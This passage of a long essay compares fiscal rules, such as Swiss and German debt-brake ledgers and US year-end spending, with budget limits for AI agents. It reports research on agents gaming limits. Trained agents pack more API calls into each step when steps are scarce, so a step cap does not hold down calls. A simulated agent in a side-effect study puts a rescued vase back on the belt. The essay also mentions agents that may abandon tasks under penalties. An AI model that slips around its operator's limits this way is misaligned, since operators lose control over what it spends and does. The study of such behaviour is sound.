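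Using the same method, Pfeil and Feld (2016) found that the brake improved the budget balance by about 3.6 percentage points on average over five years. If both figures are shares of GDP, they are hard to reconcile, because budgets 3.6 points better each year would reduce debt by about 18 points over five years, far more than Salvi and colleagues found. Both studies suggest that the brake had an effect, but neither number gives an operator a reliable measure of what such a limit achieves.

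A synthetic control also can't fully remove the selection problem. Swiss citizens approved the brake in a referendum in December 2001. If voters had by then become less tolerant of debt, federal borrowing might have fallen without the brake, and no combination of other countries would reproduce that change in attitude. In a 2018 version of their study, Salvi and colleagues credited the result to a precise target, broad coverage and strict enforcement, and warned that differences in culture and political institutions could make it less relevant elsewhere.

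Swiss cantons have a longer history with such rules. *Effects of Fiscal Rules* (2016), drawing on 85 years of Swiss experience, found that cantonal debt brakes reduced deficits, and that the effect was stronger the more closely the measure of the deficit matched the one used in the rule. In Italy too, the effect was larger on the fiscal gap than on the overall deficit. An operator who limits model spending should likewise expect the clearest effect on that spending, and not necessarily on the total bill.

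### What the newest research adds

Recent reviews are more favorable to fiscal rules than Heinemann and colleagues were. In a 2025 journal survey, *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules*, Potrafke concludes that rules reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs. In *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, a December 2025 paper for the IMF's evaluation office, Eichengreen and Gupta cite another survey that links rules to better budget balances and lower debt. They also list exceptions, including a study that found no significant effect overall. A survey of published studies inherits any bias in those studies, so the newer surveys don't settle the doubts the meta-regression raised.

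Eichengreen and Gupta cite a study which finds that fiscal rules improve budgets only where the fiscal data are good. Another study they cite finds that expenditure rules strongly benefit governments' remaining room to borrow, while budget balance rules have a weaker benefit and debt rules have none. This fits the earlier point that a debt limit gives a minister little help with next year's budget.

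World Bank economists tried to address selection by comparing 57 adoptions of fiscal rules with what would probably have happened otherwise. They used statistical weights to make countries with and without new rules more alike. The World Bank's *Five findings on fiscal rules in EMDEs* reports that budgets in emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) improved by a cumulative 1.4% of GDP over five years, excluding interest payments and the effects of boom and recession. After that the gain narrowed. Rules adopted in a weak economy often did no better than having no rule, perhaps because governments had rushed them through under pressure. Weighting can correct only for differences that economists can measure, and a government's determination to borrow less is hard to measure.

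### What carries over to agents

Of all these cases, the Italian towns are the most like AI agents, because a higher authority set the limit and mayors couldn't change it. They give some reason to expect that an enforced per-period limit will restrain an agent that would otherwise overspend. But the size of the effect in the towns can't be used to predict its size for agents, because it depended on mayors wanting re-election and voters liking low taxes, and neither explains why an agent wastes tokens on a failing tool call.

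The persistence estimates don't carry over to agents either. An excess deficit fades partly because economies recover and tax revenue returns, whereas money that an agent overspends does not come back. But an agent starts with no inherited debt, so if its total exceeds the cap even though every step stayed within its limit, either the operator derived the step limit wrongly, for instance by miscounting steps or copies, or the agent used something that the limit didn't count.

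The poor record of debt rules is not an argument against a hard limit on an agent's total, because an operator can stop an agent when it reaches the limit.

The selection problem also applies to limits on AI agents. Teams that set strict limits on their agents probably also write clearer instructions and choose cheaper models, so their bills would be lower anyway. A team that introduces a limit after an unusually large bill will probably see the next bill fall, even if the limit has no effect. Comparing such a team's bills before and after the limit is therefore about as unreliable as comparing Colombia's budget before and after a crisis.

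Operators can avoid this problem more easily than governments because they can run experiments. Ye and Tan's coding experiment compared agents with and without limits, though it changed several things at once. Their test with a shared token total comes closer to testing whether smaller limits protect a cap, but it set limits per agent rather than per step.

An operator could test step limits directly by running a few hundred similar tasks with no hard stop on the total and applying a step limit to a random half. Comparing the share of runs that exceed the intended cap in each half would show the step limit's effect. The operator would also have to compare how many tasks were finished, since a limit that stopped every agent at the second step would keep every run under the cap.

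## Carrying overspending and savings into the next period

Suppose an operator allows an agent 100 units a month, intending a total of 1,200 for the year, and the agent overspends by 10% every month. If each month starts with a fresh allowance of 100, the agent uses 1,320 units over the year. No single month's overspend looks serious, and the excess of 120 units is visible only when someone adds the months together.

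The alternative is a cumulative ledger, a running record that carries overspending and underspending into the next period. If the agent overspends by 10 in the first month, the operator cuts the second month's allowance from 100 to 90. If the agent then goes 10 over again, it spends 100, and the total is 210 instead of 200. If this continues all year, the total is 1,210 instead of 1,200. When the operator deducts each excess in full from the next allowance, the total is off only by the latest month's error, however many months have passed.

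A ledger helps even when the errors have no bias. If spending misses a monthly target of 100 by 10 each month, at random in either direction, the errors partly cancel. Without carry-over, though, the typical gap between total spending and the total target is still about 35 after twelve months (10 × √12). Full carry-over keeps that gap at 10.

All of this assumes that the spender keeps to the reduced allowance. An agent that ignores it and uses 110 a month will reach 1,320 in a year with or without a ledger. Since nobody can switch a government off, fiscal ledgers need a rule for what happens when the accumulated overspending grows too large.

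Economists call such a rule a correction mechanism. Alonso and colleagues found one in about 40% of countries with fiscal rules in 2024, up from 4% in 2000. The share is 30% in emerging markets and 10% in low-income countries. Acalin and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that only require a government to return to its limit from those that also require it to make up for past deviations. If a country with a deficit limit of 3% of GDP runs a 5% deficit for one year, the first kind requires it to go back to 3%, which leaves its debt two points of GDP higher than planned. The second kind requires it to run deficits below 3% until it has made up the two points.

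### The Swiss compensation account

Switzerland's debt brake caps federal spending at estimated receipts, adjusted for the business cycle. The Swiss parliament (Bundesversammlung) set out the bookkeeping in its budget law, the *Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt* (2005). Once parliament has approved a year's accounts, officials recalculate the ceiling using actual receipts. If spending exceeded the corrected ceiling, they debit the difference to a "compensation account", a statistical record that holds no money. If spending was below the ceiling, they credit the difference to the account.

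If the government expects receipts of 80 billion francs in a normal year and budgets and spends that amount, but receives only 79 billion, the account is debited 1 billion. The government is therefore accountable for its forecasts as well as its spending.

The government must make up a shortfall by lowering the ceiling over "several years", with no fixed deadline. If the shortfall exceeds 6% of the previous year's spending, the government must eliminate the part above 6% within three years. Parliament must then vote on the government's savings bills in the same session, bring them into force immediately, and keep to the total savings the government proposes.

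Switzerland is far from that point. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026), structural deficits, meaning those left after the cyclical adjustment, still go to the compensation account. Its accounts for 2025 show the compensation account 20.0 billion francs in credit, while 6% of that year's spending would be about 5.3 billion. Most of the credit built up before 2013, roughly two-thirds of it from receipts above forecast and a third from money that departments budgeted but did not spend. The credit can offset later errors, but the government cannot spend it or use it to plan a budget above the ceiling.

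Exceptional spending, such as pandemic aid, goes into a second ledger, the amortisation account. Switzerland's parliament normally requires the government to clear a shortfall in this account within six years. After the pandemic, that would have required saving 3.7 billion francs a year, according to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, and the government and parliament feared this would damage the economy. Parliament moved the deadline to 2035, with a possible extension to 2039, and since 2023 it has directed structural surpluses to the account.

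In 2024 the debt brake would have allowed an ordinary deficit of 504 million francs, but the government ran a surplus of 817 million. The Federal Finance Administration credited the difference, 1.3 billion, to the amortisation account and debited 897 million for that year's exceptional items. The shortfall fell by 424 million, to 26.8 billion, and in 2025 it fell by another 521 million. At the 2025 pace, repayment would take about 50 years. The pace should increase, because the government expects no exceptional financing needs in 2027. But even if a structural surplus as large as that of 2025, about 1.4 billion francs, went towards repayment every year, clearing the shortfall would take 18 years, well past either deadline. The account has kept the pandemic debt on record, but it is still unclear whether the debt will be repaid on time.

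### The German control account

Germany's federal government may borrow 0.35% of GDP a year, plus or minus an allowance for the state of the economy. *Zur Bedeutung eines positiven Saldos des Kontrollkontos für die Nettoneuverschuldung des Bundes* (2015), by the German parliament's research service, explains how borrowing is tracked against this limit. After each year ends, officials recalculate the allowance from actual GDP and subtract it from what the government borrowed. They then record the difference between the result and 0.35% of GDP in a "control account".

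The constitution requires repayment only of debits above 1.5% of GDP, and an ordinary law lowers that threshold to 1%. Legal commentators compare the amount below the threshold to an overdraft. When debits exceed it, the next year's borrowing limit falls by the excess, up to 0.35% of GDP, but only if the economy is moving back towards full capacity that year. If the account were overdrawn by 1.5% of GDP, the government would lose its entire borrowing allowance of 0.35% in the first year of recovery and another 0.15% in the second. It would never have to repay the remaining 1%.

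The research service concluded that the government could not use a credit on the account to borrow more. A credit is only borrowing that did not happen, and borrowing that amount later would defeat a rule meant to limit borrowing.

The question mattered because large credits were building up quickly in the account. From 2011 to 2015, a transitional limit on borrowing started from the 2010 deficit of 2.21% of GDP and fell in equal steps. Actual borrowing fell much faster, and the gap was expected to add about €20 billion in credits for 2015 alone. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, objected to this buffer because it would have weakened the duty to repay later overruns. A 2013 law cancelled the balance at the end of 2015. An operator who starts an agent on a generous trial allowance and carries over what it doesn't use would create the same problem.

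In 2022 the Bundesbank's *Central government's debt brake* proposed a limited use for credits, offsetting emergency loans the government already has to repay. In Switzerland the same step would reduce the amount still to be repaid from 26.3 billion francs to 6.2 billion. It would not immediately change the actual debt, but later budgets would be looser.

### Two thresholds in the EU

The EU's 2024 fiscal reform added its own control account. The Council of the EU, where member governments meet, sets a growth path for each country's net spending, which excludes items such as interest and adjusts for new tax measures. The European Commission records how far actual spending is above or below the path. The Commission must write a formal report if a country has debt above 60% of GDP, its budget is not close to balance, and its spending exceeds the path by more than 0.3% of GDP in one year or more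 than 0.6% in total.

The yearly threshold catches large overspending in a single year, and the cumulative one catches small overspending that continues for several years. A country that overspends by 0.2% of GDP every year never crosses the yearly threshold, but by the fourth year its total overspending reaches 0.8%, which crosses the cumulative threshold, and the Commission has to write a report. A country that underspends by 0.5% one year and overspends by 0.4% the next is still in credit overall but has crossed the yearly threshold, so past savings don't entitle a government to overspend heavily in one year. The sanction is weaker than in Switzerland or Germany, because the report may lead to a disciplinary procedure but does not itself lower the next year's limit.

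### A scorecard that Congress clears and deadlines that move

The US Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 has a much harsher penalty on paper. Budget officials record the estimated cost or saving of each new tax or benefit law on two scorecards, one averaging its effects over five years and the other over ten. If either scorecard shows a debit for the coming year when Congress ends its session, the president must order automatic cuts to a list of programmes, including a cut of up to 4% to Medicare, the health insurance for older people.

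Congress has never let these cuts happen. It has left the cost of some laws off the scorecards, moved debits to later years and set balances to zero. A tax and spending law of July 2025 added about $3.4 trillion to projected deficits over ten years. In November, Congress prevented the resulting cuts through the same law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. The record may still make the cost of a law more visible, but it does little to limit total borrowing because Congress can erase the debits it runs up.

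British governments have often used targets with a moving deadline. The coalition that took office in 2010 aimed to balance the day-to-day budget, adjusted for the business cycle, by the end of a five-year forecast that moved forward each year. Suppose a government meets such a target by planning deficits of 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0% of GDP over five years. If it runs 4% again in the second year and publishes the same plan starting a year later, it still meets the target. If it does this every year, after five years it has borrowed 20% of GDP, twice what the first plan showed, without missing the target.

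The Labour government's 2024 rules initially require a balanced current budget in 2029–30. Once that year is three years away, the target applies to the third year of each new forecast instead. The shorter horizon leaves less room for postponement, but the government can still put off balancing the budget because the target year keeps moving. An agent has the same loophole if it may exceed today's limit whenever its own forecast shows it back on budget within ten steps. The operator can close the loophole by fixing the step at which the agent must be back within budget.

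### What lenders pay for

The best evidence that correction mechanisms have any effect comes from borrowing costs. Acalin and colleagues studied six countries whose rules force the government to tighten its budget when debt passes set thresholds: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. In Slovakia, debt above 53% of GDP triggers a freeze on public-sector wages, and debt above 55% triggers further spending cuts. They compared each country with a synthetic control, as Salvi and colleagues did for Switzerland. Six months after the rules were approved, the extra interest that lenders charged these governments averaged 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) lower than in the synthetic controls. After a year the difference was 75 basis points. A government that refinanced €10 billion of debt at a rate 75 basis points lower would save €75 million a year.

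The result supports announcing clear consequences in advance. It doesn't show that ledgers work, because these mechanisms react to the level of debt and neither Switzerland nor Germany is in the sample. It also measures what lenders expect governments to do, and an agent has no lenders.

### When repayment makes the next period too tight

Requiring full repayment can also do harm. If an agent with a monthly limit of 100 overspends by 80 in an emergency, it has only 20 left for the next month, which may not cover ordinary work. Governments face the same problem. Germany has to start repaying its pandemic and energy-crisis loans in 2028, and *Bemerkungen 2025 zur Haushalts- und Wirtschaftsführung des Bundes* (2025), a federal audit report, projects that yearly interest costs will double by 2029. Acalin and colleagues warn against corrections that force deep cuts in a downturn, and add that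 overly tight corrections encourage governments to move spending off the books.

The usual remedy is to repay gradually, which has a drawback. The table compares four rates of repayment, assuming an allowance of 100 for each of twelve periods. The middle column shows the total if the spender exceeds its current allowance by 10 in every period. The last column shows the allowance in the period after a single overrun of 80.

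| Share of the balance repaid each period | Total after twelve overruns of 10 | Allowance after one overrun of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,320 | 100 |
| A quarter | 1,239 | 80 |
| Half | 1,220 | 60 |
| All | 1,210 | 20 |

Repaying a quarter at a time removes about two-thirds of the excess and still leaves a workable allowance after a month of heavy overspending. For most operators, this seems better than either extreme, provided they hold a reserve for the 39 that remains at the end.

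The Bundesbank has proposed a way to adjust gradually to errors in tax forecasts. When forecasters lower their estimate for a future year, the government could cover some or all of the gap with extra borrowing. The share would be a quarter if the bad news came three years ahead and all of it if it came in the final months before the budget year, when there is no time to adjust. The forecast for Germany's federal tax revenue in 2006 fell from €231 billion in 2002 to €186 billion in late 2005. Under existing practice, the government would have had to fit its 2006 budget to about €185 billion of cyclically adjusted revenue, compared with €206.5 billion under the proposal. The Bundesbank acknowledges that the method is safe only if good and bad surprises cancel out over time. If forecasters are always too optimistic, it lets debt grow beyond the limit.

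An agent's budget has an end date, so the timing of an overrun matters more than it does for a government. The formula from the $1,000 example divides what remains of the cap by the steps left, which spreads any overrun across the rest of the task. An overrun of 80 in the second of twelve months reduces the budget for each of the ten remaining months by 8, while the same overrun in the eleventh month reduces the twelfth month's budget by 80. Operators who use this formula should therefore keep most of their reserve for the end.

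### Midnight resets, rolling windows and rollover

Many limits on agents are designed to reset each period regardless of earlier spending. With a $100 daily limit that resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 at 11:30 p.m. and another $100 at 12:30 a.m. An operator who chose $100 as the most an agent could lose before someone noticed a fault has therefore allowed it to lose $200.

A rolling window fixes this by counting everything the agent spent in the previous 24 hours. After the first $100, the agent in the example has to wait until 11:30 the next night to spend more. But like a fixed daily limit, a rolling window doesn't carry overspending forward. If the last purchase of the day takes the agent to $116, the extra $16 drops out of the count a day later. Either kind of daily limit also allows about $3,000 over 30 days, even if the operator meant to spend $2,000 in total, so the operator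 still needs a running total that never resets.

Whether unused allowance carries over is a separate choice. Suppose an agent's work needs $50 and $150 on alternate days. Under a $100 daily limit with no carry-over, the agent can't finish its work on the $150 days, although it needs only $100 a day on average. If savings roll over, the $50 left from each cheaper day covers the extra $50 needed the next day. Letting savings lapse also gives whoever controls the spending a reason to use up the allowance before it expires.

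Unlimited rollover has its own danger. An agent that sits idle for 29 days could spend $3,000 on the thirtieth, and the daily limit would no longer contain a sudden fault. A ceiling on savings deals with this. Network engineers have long used such a scheme, called a token bucket, to control data traffic (its tokens are permits, unrelated to the text fragments that language models process). Allowance builds up at a steady rate *r* until it reaches a ceiling *b*, so that over any stretch of *t* days

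spending ≤ *b* + *r* × *t*.

With $100 a day and a ceiling of $300, the agent can spend at most $400 in any 24 hours and $3,300 in any 30 days.

The operator can also let the balance fall below zero when a call uses more than expected, and then deduct the overrun from the next day's allowance. In Ye and Tan's experiment, one agent exceeded its 40,000-token budget by 16,000. If that agent received 40,000 tokens for each task and the operator deducted the overrun, it would start the next task with 24,000, or with more if the operator spread the deduction over several tasks.

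A stricter variant, modeled on the Swiss and German ledgers, would let savings cover accidental overruns but never planned purchases. This keeps total spending lower but blocks some heavy days that the savings could have paid for. It suits an operator who sets a generous allowance, but works poorly for the agent that alternates between $50 and $150 days.

Whichever version operators choose, they should be reluctant to clear the balance. The command in Anthropic's Agent SDK that clears a conversation also restarts its budget, so an operator can accidentally erase the balance, as Congress does deliberately. An operator who wants to forgive an overrun can openly raise the aggregate cap and keep the record of past spending.

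### Fixed and renewed baselines for side effects

AI safety researchers faced the same choice in the late 2010s, when they were trying to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. They penalised an agent for changing its surroundings, so they had to decide what to compare those surroundings with.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several such baselines. A fixed baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start, so everything the agent has changed continues to count against it. A renewed baseline is reset at every step to the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step, so a change counts against the agent once and then becomes part of the baseline.

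A fixed baseline, which keeps counting an agent's past effects, can lead the agent to undo its own work. In one simulation, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the fixed baseline, the vase would have broken by now, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Under the renewed baseline it has no reason to do this, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe.

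Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, also chose a baseline that starts afresh. They measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step:

penalty = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing.

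Forgetting causes a problem here too. In a 2020 essay, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the agent has opened the door, a renewed baseline includes the open door, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. The fixed baseline would give it one. Comparing longer simulations of the future lets the designer penalize the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but still gives it no credit for closing the door afterwards.

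In 2020, both groups went beyond the simplest versions. Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested their penalty in a more complex game, where it reduced many side effects but modestly lowered performance. All of this work used small simulated worlds, while the commercial limits on today's agents mostly apply to tokens, dollars and steps.

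An operator can safely offset a dollar an agent overspends on Tuesday with a dollar it saved on Monday, because the saving fully makes up for the overspending. But preserving one customer's file does not make up for deleting another's. For irreversible actions, an operator would do better to keep a running count that credits cannot reduce.

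## What happens near a limit and at the end of a period

A spender can stay under a limit by using less, or by changing when the use occurs and how it is recorded. The counted figure looks the same either way, so an operator can't tell from compliance rates which has happened.

### European deficits around 3%

If the EU's 3% deficit limit influences governments, their deficits should gather near it. Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, looked for this in the budgets of European countries from 1970 to 2017. The average deficit was only slightly smaller in years when a country was subject to the limit, at 2.7% of GDP compared with 3.0% in other years. But the countries subject to the limit also differed in wealth, inflation, age of population and much else, so this simple comparison has the selection problem described earlier.

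They therefore built a better comparison group by reweighting. From past deficits, debt, inflation, income, political stability and other features, they estimated the probability *p* that a country without the limit would adopt it in a given year. Each year of data from a country without the limit then received the weight

*p* / (1 − *p*).

A year with a probability of 80% gets a weight of 4, and one with a probability of 20% gets a weight of 0.25. Luxembourg in 1989 and Iceland in 2016 count heavily, because both resembled countries about to adopt the limit. The weighted group gives an estimate of the deficits that the countries under the limit would have run without it.

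Compared with this group, the limit drew about 20 of every 100 yearly budgets towards the middle, roughly 17 from larger deficits and three from larger surpluses. Budgets became more common across a broad range, from a deficit of 4.3% of GDP to a surplus of 3.3%, and did not crowd just below the 3% limit as is popularly thought. The budget balance improved by 1.5% of GDP on average and by about twice that for governments with the largest deficits. Many of those governments were still above 3% afterwards, so the limit seems to have restrained even governments that broke it, as the Italian limit did with towns.

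Many of the countries adopted the limit in the year they joined the EU, so the method can't fully separate the effect of the limit from the effect of membership. It also uses the deficits that governments reported, and a government can improve its reported deficit without borrowing less in the long run.

### Making one year's deficit look smaller

Koen and van den Noord (2004), in *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, catalogued how EU governments did this. They distinguish one-off measures, which improve the balance for a year or a few years, from creative accounting, which improves the recorded balance but leaves the government about as rich as before. Bringing tax payments forward into this year is a one-off measure that worsens next year's balance. Several governments used creative accounting when they privatised companies, taking over each company's pension obligations in return for a lump sum.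 The EU's statistical office let them count the lump sum as revenue, even though they now owed pensions of similar value. Italy's "Eurotax" of 1997, which the government was to refund later, was both a one-off measure and creative accounting.

Many of these measures came in the years before monetary union, when countries needed deficits below 3% of GDP to qualify for the euro. Another wave came in the downturn of the early 2000s. Koen and van den Noord removed the known measures from the reported deficits of 15 countries between 1993 and 2003 to find the underlying deficits. Governments used such measures in about a third of cases where the underlying deficit was below 2% of GDP, and in two-thirds or more where it was above 6%. When the underlying deficit exceeded 3%, governments with a strong finance ministry used them less often than governments whose spending ministers had more freedom.

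These are correlations, and the list covers only measures that became public and were worth at least 0.1% of GDP. One-off measures can also be good policy. A tax amnesty may bring people into the tax system permanently, and a government may sell a building because it no longer needs it. Koen and van den Noord therefore draw firm conclusions about honest accounting but not about whether one-off measures are bad.

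Moving payments across the end of the year is harder to defend. Koen and van den Noord mention US states that, under balanced-budget rules, pushed bills, tax refunds and paydays into the first days of the next fiscal year. Suppose a state pays $1 billion in salaries on the last day of every month and its fiscal year ends on 30 June. If it moves the June payday to 1 July, that year has only eleven paydays and the deficit falls by $1 billion. The state saves no money, because the next year starts with the delayed payday. That year has twelve paydays if the state repeats the delay and thirteen if it doesn't, so the state has to keep delaying to avoid a year with a higher deficit.

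An agent with a daily limit can also move spending into the next day, for example by delaying a $20 purchase from 11:50 p.m. until 12:10 a.m., though the purchase still counts toward an aggregate cap. A yearly limit creates a new boundary each year that payments can be moved across, while a cap on a whole task has only one, at the end.

A cap on a stock, such as total debt, has its own weaknesses. In 2002 the Italian treasury replaced long-term, low-interest bonds held by the central bank with a smaller amount of bonds that paid much higher interest. Recorded debt fell by 1.9% of GDP, but later interest bills rose. If an operator caps the number of orders an agent can have open, the agent could similarly replace many small orders with fewer, larger ones.

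### The last week of September

Most US federal agencies must commit their discretionary funds by 30 September or return them to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied how this deadline affects spending in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*

Their explanation applies even to careful officials. Suppose an agency has $12 million for the year and normally needs $1 million a month, but an emergency could cost another $2 million, so it postpones $2 million of less urgent purchases. If no emergency comes, it enters September with $3 million, and any money left on 1 October is worth nothing to the agency. It will therefore buy anything even slightly useful, including things worth far less than they cost. Agencies may also fear that Congress will take unspent money as a sign that they need less.

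In a 2013 version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney used data on 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. If agencies had spread their contracts evenly, 1.9% of spending would have fallen in the last week of the year. The actual share was 8.7%, or 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Every major agency showed a surge. The surge was large for construction, office furniture and computer systems, where officials can choose the timing. It was very small for fuel, because the law forbids agencies from using this year's money to stock up for next year.

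The deadline affected purchases even in the last hours of the fiscal year. A former procurement officer on the West Coast recalled that colleagues in the east, whose fiscal year had just ended, called at 9 p.m. every 30 September to ask whether the office could use money in its remaining three hours. The contract data fit this account. On the last day of the year, spending on contracts below $100,000 rose by 75% in the Pacific time zone. Larger contracts, which face more oversight, showed no such effect.

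A surge alone doesn't prove waste, since an agency could plan good projects in advance and sign the contracts in September if money remained. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at the quality ratings that agencies gave 686 large computing projects, worth $130 billion in total, for a public website. According to the American Economic Association, which published the 2017 version of the paper, 25.79% of projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.04% of those begun earlier. The odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects.

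The gap came from the ratings by agencies' chief information officers, not from the separate scores for cost and punctuality. It was similar where the officer had arrived recently and was less likely to remember which projects had been rushed, which suggests that officers weren't just marking down projects for that reason. The gap also persisted among contracts from the same contracting office, so weaker offices that tend to sign late don't seem to explain it. Haste probably contributed, since competitive contracts in the last week were more likely to attract only one bid.

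The Department of Justice is an exception that supports the explanation. It can carry unused money for computing projects into the next year, and it had no year-end surge in spending on them or drop in their quality. This is weak evidence by itself, because it covers one agency with few projects. Liebman and Mahoney also modeled agency spending to estimate the gain from carrying money over. In their model, full carry-over would let Congress get the same value from 87 cents as it now gets from a dollar. Letting agencies keep unused money for only three months achieved almost three-quarters of that gain, because even a short extension lets them avoid the least useful purchases.

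Chicago Booth reports that Liebman and Mahoney argue Congress should not spend agencies' savings on other purposes or cut their later budgets by the same amount, because agencies would then have no reason to save. They accept that letting agencies carry over unspent money also gives Congress less control and may encourage officials to put off decisions.

With AI agents, a similar rush would most likely come from the people who use them. A developer whose $500 monthly allowance lapses on the 31st has a reason to start jobs on the 30th that are barely worth running, and a stronger reason if the administrator bases next month's allowance on this month's use. The short extension in Liebman and Mahoney's model suggests that an operator could prevent much of this by letting unused allowance last a few weeks longer.

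### Agents that spend their allowance too early

Agents left to themselves may make the opposite mistake. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave agents 60 mathematical problems, one at a time, and let them write only three reusable scripts. Three of the eight problem families were common, averaging about 17 problems each, and five were rare, averaging about two. The agents couldn't solve the problems without a script, so writing one for a rare family wasted a third of the allowance. The best approach was to skip the first problem from each family and write a script only when a second one appeared.

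Wang and Xu also presented the same sequence to the agents as a game with colored balls, in which the agents could choose three colors to keep.

| Share of choices made the first time a type appeared | Colored balls | Writing scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 100% |

All four models waited for evidence in the game but hardly ever did so when they had to write working code. In the coding version, Opus mentioned its allowance only when little of it was left. The mathematics wasn't the obstacle, because the models still made no more than a third of their choices at first sight when they saw the real problems but only had to say which types they wanted to keep. Three of them stopped rationing once they had to submit code with each choice, and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped once it had to write and run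 full scripts.

A federal agency holds money back and rushes to spend it in September, at the end of the fiscal year, whereas these agents had used up their allowance by the time they knew what they needed. Carrying unused allowance forward therefore helps the agency but not an agent that uses everything at the start. For such an agent, an operator could release the allowance in stages, for example one script in each third of the task.

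### Training agents to keep to a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested whether training can teach an agent to pace itself. They used two small versions of the language model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran most of the tests in AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing code that sends requests (API calls) to apps. Each block of code the agent submits is one step and can contain several calls. They also used a simple grid-based game.

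They trained separate agents for budgets of steps, tokens and API calls. In each training run they drew one of six budget sizes at random, and after every step they told the agent how much remained. They compared eleven training objectives (rules for scoring a run). One rewarded only task success, and the other ten also took the budget into account.

Stating the budget in the prompt did not reliably get untrained models to finish the task within it. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model did so in only 37% of runs and the smaller one in 19%. The larger model kept to its token budgets in fewer than half of runs. Training on task success alone improved results, but the agents used about the same amount whether the stated budget was small or large. Training on the better budget-based objectives raised both success within budget and compliance, including at budget sizes not seen in training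 and on a different set of tasks.

The table compares five of these objectives. In all of them, a success within budget scores 1 and a failure within budget scores 0. The last column shows how many percentage points each objective's share of tasks finished within budget fell below the best objective's share at the same budget size, averaged across budget sizes.

| Treatment of overspending in training | Score for a run that goes over budget | Average gap to the best |
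|---|---|---|
| Two penalties combined | Loses up to 0.5 for overspending at all and up to 0.5 more for the amount | 2.9 |
| No reward | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gradual penalty | Loses more as the overspend grows, up to 1 | 3.8 |
| Fixed penalty | −1 | 6.0 |
| Hard stop | None, because the run ends at the limit | 7.6 |

The fixed penalty generally gave the best compliance, but agents finished somewhat fewer tasks. The gradual penalty ranked first at more individual budget sizes than any other objective. The hard stop did surprisingly badly. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from overspending and earning nothing, which a hard stop during training prevents. They say that a strict budget still needs a hard stop once the agent is in use, since none of the objectives produced perfect compliance.

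They tested only two small models from one family in simulated settings, and ran most comparisons only once. The ranking of the leading objectives could well change with other models. The finding that a stated budget doesn't guarantee compliance is better supported, because Liu and colleagues found that strong models also went over budget despite regular updates on their spending.

### Packing more calls into each step

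Agents trained on three of the budget-based objectives also made more API calls per step when the budget was tight, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Agents trained only on task success made about one call per step at any budget.

The prompt told every agent to put several calls into one step where possible, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. Training taught the agents to follow that advice, and more closely when steps were scarce.

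Whether packing is useful depends on why the operator limits steps. If the aim is to save tokens, packing helps because the agent rereads the history fewer times. Suppose a task needs 19 calls and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history. With one call per step, the agent rereads 171,000 tokens over 19 steps. With 1.9 calls per step, it finishes in 10 steps and rereads about 86,000.

But if the operator limits steps in order to limit calls, packing is a leak. The number of calls is

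calls = steps × calls per step,

and a step limit holds down only the first factor. An operator who expects about one call per step and allows ten steps will get about 19 calls. If each call costs $1 or sends a message to a customer, the agent has done nearly twice what the operator intended without breaking any limit. The answer is to count calls directly. Lamb and colleagues did this in a separate test and told the agents that packing would save nothing. Those agents used more calls on harder tasks but barely adjusted to the size of the allowance, which suggests that the calls a task needs are harder to economise on than steps.

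Packing also removes chances to notice a mistake. In the grid game, an agent could submit several moves as one turn, but it saw nothing until they had all finished. An agent that deletes files in one block of code may likewise discover the first error only after the last deletion. If a person approves each step, packing makes each approval cover more actions. An operator could allow packing for calls that only read information and require a separate step for each irreversible action.

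### Hurrying and stopping early

An agent that fears a penalty can also give up too soon. The fixed penalty in Lamb and colleagues' study shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent near its limit has a probability *p* of finishing in time and will otherwise overspend. If an overspent run scores 0, carrying on has an expected score of *p*, which is never worse than stopping. If it scores −1, the expected score is

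*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so stopping is better whenever *p* is below one half. An agent with a 40% chance of success would abandon the task. Lamb and colleagues likewise suspect that the strong penalty made agents hesitant near the limit, though they didn't test this directly.

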